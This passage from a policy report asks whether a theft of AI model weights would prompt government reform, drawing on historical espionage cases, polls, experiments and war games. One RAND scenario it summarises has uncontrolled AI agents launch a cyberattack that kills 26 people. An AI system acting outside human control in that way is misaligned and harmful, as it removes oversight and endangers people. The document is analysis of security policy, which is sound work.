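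The NNSA scores 3 because it is an agency with its own statute, though it sits inside the Energy Department and a stricter reader could score it 2. Earlier proposals to dismantle the department had all failed, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOE's security troubles*, but the scandal got a milder version passed. Republicans had also spent years attacking Clinton over China. Government Executive's *Debate over restructuring Energy Department heats up* (1999) reported that the plans punished the department's officials while protecting the contractors who ran the laboratories. AI companies would presumably try to steer blame in the same way.

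Prosecutors charged Lee in December 1999, two months after Clinton signed the law. The 59 counts concerned nuclear codes that he had copied onto portable tapes, and none accused him of giving anything to China. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count and prosecutors dropped the other 58. The judge apologised to him, but Congress left the NNSA in place.

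Congress acted before any court had looked at the evidence, and Time's *Report Explodes Over Nuke-Lab Bureaucrats* had reported that June that there was no proof China had obtained Lee's codes. The case therefore partly shows that a government can reorganise on an attribution it merely believes. But there was never serious doubt that China had details of American warheads, because the document existed, and only the claim that Lee had supplied them collapsed.

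The NNSA's creation didn't depend on Lee's guilt. Rudman argued that the Energy Department's security was bad regardless of who had exploited it, and legislators could agree on that without knowing who the thief was. After a theft of weights, evidence that an AI laboratory had ignored security warnings might therefore matter as much as proof that Beijing was behind it. However, the negligent body in the NNSA's case was a government department, and Congress could not reorganise a private laboratory by statute in the same way.

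The wrong accusation against Lee did lasting harm. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle his claim over leaks to the press. The suspicion also made Asian-American scientists wary of the nuclear laboratories, which had relied on them.

It is unclear whether the NNSA made the secrets safer. In 2002 an outside commission found that poor management at the Energy Department was still impairing its security. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at Oak Ridge and reached the building that holds the country's stock of bomb-grade uranium.

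### The stolen personnel files

In April 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources department, discovered that hackers had been in its systems for months. They had taken records on more than 21 million people, including the forms in which applicants for a security clearance list their relatives, debts, drug use and foreign friends. A foreign intelligence service could use those forms to find people to blackmail or recruit.

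The government disclosed the OPM theft in June 2015. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, soon called China the leading suspect. He also said that one had to salute the Chinese for the operation, and that American spies would have done the same given the chance. The White House made no formal accusation, though John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, publicly blamed China in 2018. American officials usually accept spying on governments but object to stealing from companies. A president might therefore be readier to blame China for stealing weights from a private company, unless Beijing had taken them for its intelligence analysts.

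The government counted the people whose records were stolen, but nobody published an estimate of what China gained. The victims included much of the federal workforce, including many of the officials who would design the response. Katherine Archuleta, the office's director, resigned on 10 July, a day after the government announced the full total.

On 22 January 2016, about seven months after the disclosure of the OPM theft, the White House announced a National Background Investigations Bureau. According to Nextgov's *White House announces new agency to handle federal background checks* (2016), it would absorb the office that did about 95 per cent of federal background checks. The bureau stayed inside OPM, but the Defense Department took over its computers and their security. According to CyberScoop's *New background check agency announced in wake of OPM hacks*, the bureau's purpose was to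 protect personal information better. The theft was clearly the main cause of this reform, which scores 2.

The later transfer of the new bureau's background checks to the Defense Department scores 3, but the theft explains less of it. Defense One (2019) reports that the bureau's backlog passed 725,000 investigations in early 2018, and that Congress ordered the Pentagon to do its own checks, about 70 per cent of the total. An executive order of April 2019 transferred the rest. Nextgov's *Background checks move to DOD* (2019) links the transfer to the hack, but the backlog alone would have been a good reason for it. Part of the backlog came from OPM's 2014 decision to drop its largest background-check contractor, made before it discovered the theft. The transfer also partly reversed an earlier one. According to DCSA, the Pentagon agency that now does the vetting, OPM had taken over the Defense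 Department's investigations in 2005.

A government can thus move a job from one agency to another after a theft without officially naming the thief. It helped that the government was correcting its own carelessness, that the job had changed hands before, and that no company had to be persuaded to give anything up.

Protection of the records themselves improved less. *Personnel Vetting* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that nine years after the theft, the Defense Department still used some of OPM's old systems for background checks and had not completed all the steps needed to plan for their security.

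## Spy scandals and hacks that changed little

Most spy cases lead only to a prison sentence. In the 1980s, American counterintelligence arrested or stopped more than 60 Americans who had spied or tried to, according to *Decade of the Spy*, an official history of the period. Few of those cases changed any institution. The five cases below were much bigger than average. In four of them the government could clearly identify the foreign state responsible, yet none led to a new agency.

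### The Walker ring, 1985

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist with a failed restaurant and heavy debts, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1967 and offered material that would let Moscow read the Navy's messages. He spied for more than 17 years and recruited his brother, his son and a friend, according to ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022). His former wife eventually told the FBI, which arrested him in May 1985. He pleaded guilty that October and agreed to tell investigators what he had handed over.

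The codes went out of date, as model weights do. The Navy changed its cipher settings daily, so Moscow needed new deliveries, and Walker was useful to it only while he or his friend still had access.

Walker's guilty plea, a little over five months after his arrest, settled who had received the codes, but the damage was harder to measure. In October 1986 the Senate intelligence committee said that the recent spy cases had done "billions of dollars of actual and potential damage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Charges Spy Damage Total in Billions* (1986). That figure combined several cases and mixed harm already done with harm that might follow. Soviet knowledge of the Navy's codes would have mattered most in a war, and none happened. Alarm was high because so many other arrests followed Walker's that journalists called 1985 the year of the spy.

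The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, appointed the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices five weeks after the arrest. Its report, *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), appeared that November with 63 unanimous recommendations. The commission found real weaknesses. Almost four million people handled classified information, and for clearances below top secret, investigators looked at little more than a personal history form and government records. The Pentagon office that made security policy had only one or two people for some very large programmes.

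Even so, the commission judged the system "reasonably effective" and wanted to improve it at modest cost. It proposed bag searches, a special programme for people with access to codes, and a rule against working alone with top-secret material, which resembles the two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard for AI laboratories. It also asked for an advisory board and a "modest" increase in staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept., Adhering to Panel's Recommendation, Orders Security Inspection* reported that the Pentagon soon ordered security inspections. Congress made peacetime espionage by members of the armed forces a capital offence. These are new rules and score 1 on the reorganisation scale.

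The commission's membership may explain some of its caution. Most of its 14 members, including the directors of the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, held senior Pentagon posts. By contrast, the Rudman panel of 1999, which proposed a new nuclear agency, was reviewing a department its members did not run. If a government asked the heads of AI laboratories to review their own security after a theft, they would probably also recommend cautious steps such as more inspections.

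Some people involved thought the scandal had achieved more. An official told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the year of the spy was "the catalyst" that ended years of debate about strengthening counterespionage. The CIA did open a counterintelligence centre in 1988, which would score 2, but Walker had spied on the Navy, and the CIA may have been responding to the loss of its own agents. In 1986 the Senate committee complained that the intelligence agencies refused to cooperate fully with one another. By 1989 it found that many of the earlier measures "were faltering as a result of diminishing resources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bloch Case Debated* (1989). Congress did not make it a legal duty to tell the FBI about suspected leaks until 1994, after the Ames case.

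The Walker case therefore involved no loss that people could easily picture. There was also no plan for a new structure, since neither the commission nor the senators had asked for a new agency.

### Robert Hanssen, 2001

In February 2001 the FBI arrested its own agent Robert Hanssen, who had spied for Moscow on and off since 1979, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). Prosecutors said he had exposed dozens of American agents and informants, at least three of whom were later executed (Los Angeles Times, 2003). Ames had betrayed some of the same people. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster, called the case "possibly the worst intelligence disaster in U.S. history".

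The attribution and the loss were about as clear in the Hanssen case as in the Ames case, but President Clinton had already ordered the obvious reform in a directive called "Counterintelligence for the 21st Century", signed a few weeks before Hanssen's arrest. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC)* dates it to 5 January 2001, while the FBI (2001) gave 28 December 2000. The directive created a national counterintelligence executive and a board of directors chaired by the head of the FBI, where Hanssen was still working. The Federation of American Scientists (2001) called the new structure "something less than a bold new departure", because the executive's office could coordinate other agencies but could not run operations or investigations.

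If the FBI had caught Hanssen three months earlier, the directive would look like a response to his spying, and this case would probably count as a scandal that led to reform. That is a good reason to distrust arguments that rely only on the order of events, including several in this comparison.

The FBI tightened its rules after the arrest, for example by giving lie-detector tests to more of its staff. But fourteen months later it still did not control its case files adequately, according to the Webster commission's findings in Route Fifty's *FBI study* (2002). The larger changes came after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the FBI made preventing terrorism its priority. It also set up a separate security division that December, and Congress wrote the counterintelligence executive into law in 2002. The Hanssen case probably contributed to both the new division and the new law, and it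 would score 2 if it were their main cause. A score of 1 seems fairer, because the executive's office already existed and the FBI was reorganising anyway.

The missing condition in the Hanssen case was lasting alarm, because the September 11 attacks took over the country's attention less than seven months after his arrest. A theft of weights disclosed shortly before a war or a financial crisis could lose public attention just as quickly.

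### Chinese military hacking, 2013 to 2015

In February 2013 the American security firm Mandiant traced years of hacks of Western companies to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers by name and the FBI published their photographs, a level of precision few governments have matched when attributing hacking.

In 2013, a private American commission estimated that intellectual property theft cost the United States more than $300 billion a year. The estimate covered all such theft by every country, and nobody could say how much of the loss the five officers had caused. Ordinary people had little reason to feel robbed, and companies that did business in China stood to gain little by complaining publicly.

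The government responded with diplomacy. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of foreign hackers. That summer, shortly before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, officials told the press they might use it against Chinese companies. In September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015*. China made a similar promise to Britain a month later, and the G20 countries accepted the principle in November.

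The agreement did not cover spying for national security. If a Chinese intelligence service copied an American model for its own analysts, Beijing could argue that it had broken no promise. That argument would be hard to make if a Chinese company later sold the model.

No agency was reorganised in response to the hacking. The sanctions order scores 1 here because it applied an existing emergency-powers law to new conduct, though one could reasonably call it a new power and give it a 2.

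#### Did the thefts fall?

The security firm FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups between early 2013 and June 2016, 182 of them at American companies, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* (2016). The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy* reported that the number had dropped from 60 or 70 a month to about five. FireEye's total averages about six new break-ins a month over the 42 months, so the figures are consistent only if the monthly number includes intrusions that were still going on. John Carlin, the Justice Department official responsible for national security, confirmed a change.

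There were several reasons to doubt that the agreement had worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016) warned that the hackers might have become stealthier, and Carlin said the remaining attacks were more focused. The security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, so some hackers may have switched to targets in other countries. The FBI's report of a 53 per cent rise in economic espionage by hackers from 2014 to 2015, cited in The Cipher Brief's *Trust but Verify*, is poor evidence that the agreement failed, because most of that period came before it.

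The decline in Chinese hacking of American companies was probably real, since both the security firm FireEye and the Justice Department saw it. But the 2015 agreement can't have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, around the time the United States indicted five Chinese military officers and more than a year before Obama and Xi met. FireEye attributed the decline to "a confluence of events". In December 2018, American officials charged two hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security and accused China of breaking its promise.

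The dispute matters here because an agreement is a plausible alternative to reform after a theft of weights, and it would be hard to check whether the other side was keeping it. *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (Porter, 2017) suggests that private security firms could help judge compliance. These firms can count break-ins at their customers, but that count would not reveal a copy of a model running on an intelligence service's computers.

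### The Shadow Brokers, 2016 to 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used the tool for five years. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency had warned Microsoft, which issued a fix a month before the release, but had not warned the public.

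Many organisations had not installed the fix. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. Russian hackers then built EternalBlue into NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, according to Westfield's *Ghost hackers* (2026).

The Shadow Brokers leak of NSA hacking tools is the historical case that most resembles a theft of weights. The thief copied a digital capability that was expensive to develop, the owner still had it, and anyone with moderate skill could then use it. People also adapted the stolen tools, much as a thief could fine-tune a model. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that someone modified one tool to work against newer versions of Cisco's equipment.

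But a fix for one Windows flaw makes EternalBlue useless against every computer that installs it. A capable model can look for new flaws, so no single fix would disarm it. The Shadow Brokers also gave their tools away, while a state that stole weights would normally want to keep them to itself. If the weights then leaked from that state, the case would closely resemble this one.

Attribution was clearly the missing condition. Sophos' *Shadow Brokers cause ongoing headache for NSA* (2017) relays a New York Times report that, after 15 months, NSA investigators and the FBI still did not know whether an outsider had hacked the agency, an insider had leaked the tools, or both. The government had arrested three NSA employees since 2015 for taking classified files, but it never publicly established that any of them was the source.

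*Who Are the Shadow Brokers?* (Schneier, 2017) argued by elimination that Russia was responsible for the leak of NSA hacking tools. Israel and France could have hacked the NSA but would not have risked American anger by publishing the tools, and North Korea and Iran probably lacked the skill. That left Russia and China, and China was trying to get on with Washington at the time. The argument is sensible, but a government could hardly impose sanctions based on it. The case was still unsolved in 2026.

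Officials blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, so most people focused on the attackers, and few asked who had stolen the NSA tools used in the attacks. These attacks did the worst damage, and they came nine or ten months after the first disclosure. If a stolen model helped someone kill people, the public might likewise blame the person who used it and lose interest in the original theft.

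In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when agencies must tell software makers about flaws they have found, a step that scores 1. In the autumn of 2016 the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence had reportedly urged Obama to make larger changes by replacing the NSA's director and giving the NSA and the military's Cyber Command separate leaders. Obama backed the split, but it never happened. Governments find it hard to discuss the failure of an agency whose work is secret, and in this case the NSA was also one of the investigators.

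### Salt Typhoon, 2024

In late 2024 American officials said that Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into the country's largest telephone companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. The hackers stole call records and recorded conversations of senior political figures. Their targets reportedly included Donald Trump and JD Vance, then running for president and vice president. In a later advisory, the FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called it the worst telecommunications hack in the nation's history.

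The government openly named China, so the attribution is about as clear as in the 2014 indictment, though Beijing denies it. But nobody has put a figure on the loss, and a stolen call record has no obvious price. Most customers noticed nothing, since their phones kept working and they lost no money.

The government's main responses have had mixed fortunes.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major hacks, had begun investigating Salt Typhoon when the new Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. The administration also dismissed the members of all other advisory committees at the Department of Homeland Security (The Record, *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*). That May, four Democratic senators asked the department to restore the board. Lawfare noted that the administration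 had kept the order that founded the board but had not appointed new members.

In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon hacks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law required telephone companies to secure their networks. Its next chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that the ruling "exceeded the agency's authority", according to Federal News Network's *FCC to vote on reversing cyber rules adopted after Salt Typhoon hack* (2025). The industry's lawyers said it would undermine voluntary cooperation with the government. The commission reversed it that November. In September 2026, Warner and the Republican Ted Cruz introduced a bill in response to the hacks and the reversal, according to DiMolfetta's *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026). It would set up a working group to write best practices and offer companies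 a certificate. Companies could ignore both the practices and the certificate, as The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* explains.

In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the Treasury sanctioned a Sichuan company for direct involvement in Salt Typhoon. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, to protect a trade truce with Beijing.

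The FCC has become stricter again, at least with companies that handle international traffic. An order it approved on 29 October 2026 gives companies licensed to carry international calls a year from the order's effective date to meet baseline cybersecurity standards, according to *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026). They may keep their existing equipment from suppliers on the FCC's list of security risks but may not add more. In November the commission barred three Chinese state-owned carriers from getting American phone numbers directly, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to BGR's *The Latest FCC Ban Is Going After Scam Callers* (2026). This ban was partly meant to stop scam calls, so it is at best an indirect response to Salt Typhoon.

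*Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, had found in August that the same three carriers remained deeply embedded in the American internet long after regulators had denied or revoked their licences. One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The FBI said in 2026 that the threat from Salt Typhoon was "still very much ongoing" (The Straits Times, *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US*).

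The case scores 1 rather than 0 mainly because of the October order. The scale cannot record that the government also lost an investigative body. The timing probably weakened the response to Salt Typhoon, because the disclosure came just before a change of president and the new officials had little attachment to their predecessors' rules. More surprisingly, the response was not larger even though the hackers had reportedly targeted the man who became president.

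### Nine cases compared

The table compares these five cases with the four that led to new agencies or powers. It rates each of the three conditions as clear, partial or absent, as defined at the beginning, based on what people knew when the government was deciding how to respond. The last column includes only the change that the scandal itself seems to have caused.

| Case | Attribution | Measurable loss | Public alarm | All change that followed | Change owed to the scandal |
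|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic spies, 1940s | Clear | Absent | Partial | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Walker ring, 1985 | Clear | Partial | Partial | 2 | 1 |
| Aldrich Ames, 1994 | Clear | Clear | Partial | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear laboratories, 1999 | Partial | Absent | Partial | 3 | 3 |
| Robert Hanssen, 2001 | Clear | Clear | Partial | 2 | 1 |
| Chinese military hacking, 2013–15 | Clear | Partial | Partial | 1 | 1 |
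| Personnel files, 2015 | Partial | Partial | Partial | 3 | 2 |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | Absent | Partial | Partial | 1 | 1 |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Clear | Absent | Partial | 1 | 1 |

The three conditions don't distinguish the cases that led to reorganisation from those that didn't. Attribution was clear in two of the four cases that led to reorganisation and in four of the five others. If attribution made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 40 per cent of the time. Ames and Hanssen score the same on all three conditions but had different outcomes. No case fully met all three conditions, so the table doesn't show what would happen if one did.

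Public alarm is rated "partial" in every row, so that column can't be used to compare the cases. A "clear" rating depends partly on months of polling, which few of these cases have. Under a looser standard, Ames, Walker and the nuclear laboratories would probably score higher than the others, and Walker would still be an exception.

Two other features better explain which cases led to reform. In all four that did, the government owned what was stolen, so Congress or the president could reorganise the responsible office directly. The two cases where the victims were companies, the Chinese military hacking and Salt Typhoon, produced rules at most. In three of the four reform cases, a bill or recommendation already existed. In the fourth, the theft of the personnel files, the job of vetting had moved between the same two departments before. That fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, though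 the failed plan to split the NSA from Cyber Command shows that a ready proposal isn't enough.

This is weak evidence because there are only nine cases, and they were chosen for their known outcomes, four because they led to reform and five because they did not. One person scored the cases by judgement, and small changes to the scores would alter the result. For example, if the nuclear laboratories and the personnel files were rescored as clear attributions, which some people would accept, attribution would be clear in all four cases that led to reform.

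Hindsight also weakens the point about ready proposals, because historians can easily find the drafts behind a law that passed, while a plan that went nowhere may have left little trace. Four of the nine cases led to reform, but all nine were famous, so that share is far too high an estimate for spy cases in general, as the 60 or so American spies of the 1980s suggest.

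## Polls, experiments and war games on how people and governments would react

Public alarm was rated only "partial" in all nine of those cases, partly because few of them had months of polling. For AI, there are polls of Americans from before any theft of weights became public. Researchers have also asked people how they would respond to imaginary cyberattacks, and have had officials respond to imaginary AI crises.

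### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) includes the question closest to weight theft. In May the group, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 750 Republican voters how concerned they were that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals, or hostile governments" could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans. Forty-three per cent were very concerned and 40 per cent somewhat concerned. The question is about misuse by any of these actors, so the answers don't separate voters who feared terrorists from those who feared Chinese spies. The group has also held a panel on distillation and the theft of weights, but the poll question doesn't measure voters' concern about either.

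A 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington group concerned with technology and national security, found that 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, including 43 per cent who thought it very likely. Because the total was already so high before any theft, a poll taken a week after one could show only a small increase in that figure. The share answering "very likely" could rise much further, so it would be a better measure of alarm.

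Public views of the American lead matter too, since months of lead are the best available measure of the loss. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults in late June and found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. About three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced than thought the United States was, though many weren't sure. American models are several months ahead on most tests, so a government that announced the loss of a six-month lead would have to persuade much of the public that the lead had existed. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports more hawkish views than Pew, perhaps because of the wording or the date. It also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about leadership, so the public might become easier to alarm as more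 people use these systems.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April. A majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even when told that this might give China the lead. If that preference survived a theft, a president who responded by speeding up AI development, as Truman did with the hydrogen bomb after Klaus Fuchs's spying was exposed, would be acting against the wishes of most voters.

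Voters also seem more willing to accept oversight of AI companies than compulsion. In the poll of Republicans, 77 per cent supported a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI for national security risks before its release, although the question attributed the plan to President Trump, which must have raised support. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February survey of 1,976 adults, in which 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply and 35 per cent supported it. The government was then in dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models, so some respondents probably sided with the company. People would have less sympathy for a laboratory whose weights had just been stolen.

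People may worry less about the theft of model weights than about losing their jobs to AI. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, and a threat to one's own job is easier to picture than a copied file. None of the results above ranks espionage against that fear, so this is a guess. A theft of weights would not close petrol stations, so it may also draw less attention than a cyberattack that disrupts people's lives. A week after hackers shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol to the American east coast, in May 2021, 85 per cent of Americans had heard of it, according to a YouGov poll that the Chicago Council on Global Affairs cites.

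People can tell a pollster that they are very concerned without having to act on it. These surveys can show how many people already accept that foreign states might use AI against them, but not whether those people would press their representatives for months, which the condition of public alarm requires.

### Experiments on cyberattacks

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, so any difference in the answers should come from the detail that changed. Schneider (2018) describes a design with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and its effects included economic damage and loss of life.

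Kreps and Schneider (2019) found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage. Kreps and Das (2017) found that deaths raised support for retaliating. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how the public reacts to covert attacks, reviews both results and notes that the first has no clear explanation, given that cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects. It adds that individual concern about cybersecurity is low and hard to change.

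Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary event at once to measure how much each one matters. People generally supported replying in kind, and favoured harsher retaliation as the economic damage and the number of deaths rose, or when a state agency or a terrorist group was responsible. This gives some support to two of the three conditions, a named state and a larger loss. A theft of weights, though, would not have killed anyone, and the reported economic damage would depend on what estimate officials could defend.

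The closest test of public reaction to espionage concerns the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers used an American company's software to spy on government agencies and businesses. According to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, 42 per cent of Americans wanted offensive retaliation, by cyber or physical means, 42 per cent preferred sanctions, 9 per cent wanted only a public denunciation, and 6 per cent opposed any response. When the researchers instead described a hypothetical "physical, in-person attack" in which Russian agents stole large amounts of personal data, more than two thirds wanted offensive retaliation.

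If people react so differently to a burglar and a hacker, how a model is stolen could matter as much politically as how valuable it is. A spy who carried the weights out on a drive would then cause more anger than an intruder in Shanghai who copied the same file. But the comparison is imperfect, because SolarWinds was a real event with months of news behind it, the burglary was invented, and the word "attack" may have influenced the answers. Personal data also belongs to the people answering the survey, while weights belong to a company.

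Other results point towards restraint. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes a set of cyber conflict games followed by a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent wanted minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent wanted offensive escalation. Schneider later summarised the research by saying that cyberattacks "aren't unusually escalatory" (quoted in Marks, 2019, *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*).

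#### How sure people need to be

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* describes an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose among economic, diplomatic and military responses to cyberattacks, with varying certainty about who was responsible. Support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. The size of the effect depended on the suspect, because respondents relied on their existing beliefs about the country and gave allies the benefit of the doubt more readily than rivals. According to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), co-author Ryan Shandler wants governments to pay more attention to how the public experiences cyberattacks, since voters won't support retaliation every time.

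China is in the rival group. The conservative think tank American Compass (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans with YouGov in May and found that they see China as a rival or adversary, although 59 per cent still judged the opening of trade with it mostly positive. So an accusation as hedged as the one about distillation, or a newspaper report citing anonymous officials, might be enough for many voters.

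Public reaction would depend partly on who made the accusation. In *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022), Leal and Musgrave tested how endorsements by politicians, intelligence agencies and independent groups affect confidence in an attribution, and found that Americans were polarised, especially about the threat from Russia. A president who blamed China for a theft and asked Congress for new powers in the same week would probably meet some distrust because of this polarisation.

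These experiments suggest that after a theft that killed nobody, most Americans would support sanctions, perhaps four in ten would want to hit back, and few would want to go much further. The researchers asked about retaliation, so the results don't show what people would want done at home. A voter could oppose hacking a Chinese company and still want soldiers guarding American laboratories. Another could feel that sanctions had settled the matter, and retaliation would then take the place of reform, much as the 2015 agreement with Xi did. Respondents also answered within minutes of reading a story, so the experiments can't show how long their anger would last.

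### Officials in simulated crises

RAND has built a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Over two hours, 10 to 16 players, usually in the roles of cabinet members on the National Security Council, discuss a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and recommend a response to the president. In an account of the series' first year, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and wrote that the aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

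*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis game, played four times, that begins with a huge cyberattack on cars, drones, robots, and power and water systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

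All four groups spent time on whether China was behind the attack, because their planned responses to each possible culprit were incompatible. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for trouble around Taiwan. They wanted a coalition that included China if terrorists were responsible, and needed China's immediate help to lock down networks if the cause was a runaway AI. The designers had hidden the culprit, so attribution was likely to become the main topic. More usefully, players listed "no-regret" steps they were willing to take without knowing who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

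Better protection for AI laboratories would belong on that list after a theft, because it makes sense whoever the thief was. A government must identify the thief before it can retaliate, but it can reorganise its own security without knowing who was responsible, as happened after the theft of the personnel files. Attribution may therefore matter less for a security shock than the three conditions imply.

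Only two of the four groups discussed how the public would respond, even though 26 people had died. In the first turn, those two groups mainly wanted to prevent panic. If real cabinet members think the same way, they would first respond to public alarm after a theft by trying to reduce it.

In a second RAND exercise, players' responses depended on what they thought the United States would lose by falling behind. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs in which American intelligence learns that China has started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI first and asks for government help. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage called for aggressive action that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.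 Others worried more about safety and preferred an understanding with Beijing, even if that meant giving up some of the American lead. Nobody present could check the technical claims on which these judgements depended, and players wanted the government to be able to.

The same division would probably appear after a theft of weights. Officials who believed the stolen model gave China a permanent advantage would support emergency measures, while those who accepted the estimate of about six months might see no reason to hurry. Neither RAND scenario involves a theft, but *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) includes more counterintelligence among the ideas that came out of ten exercises with 119 participants. More counterintelligence would expand existing work, so it would not by itself change the rating on the reorganisation scale.

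In several games about ordinary cyberattacks, players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack, according to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). One player described the need to "hurry up and wait". *Red Kraken*, a 2026 game from the Washington think tank CSIS, features a Chinese cyber campaign that preserves ambiguity, and a careful thief of weights would try to do the same. So uncertainty about a rival seems to hold officials back more than the public, who rely on what they already think of China.

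European officials have played similar games. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France acted as cabinet members. The culprits in their scenario were criminals who misused a frontier model, so the players did not face the question of a foreign state's guilt in the same way.

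War games can show which facts officials ask for first and where they disagree. They can't establish how often a real government would choose one option over another, because they are run only a few times, the designers decide what the players know, and the players don't have to get legislation through Congress.

### AI 2027

The best-known fictional theft of weights is in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote as their best guess about the near future. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

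In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By January 2027 its newest model, Agent-2, has tripled the speed of its research. The company keeps the model in-house and shows it to the government. Someone raises the possibility of nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers warn against it, and he only adds security requirements to the company's defence contract. In February China steals the weights. An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network traffic notices the transfer, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are "unmistakable".

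The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has already moved much of its computing power into a heavily protected zone. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

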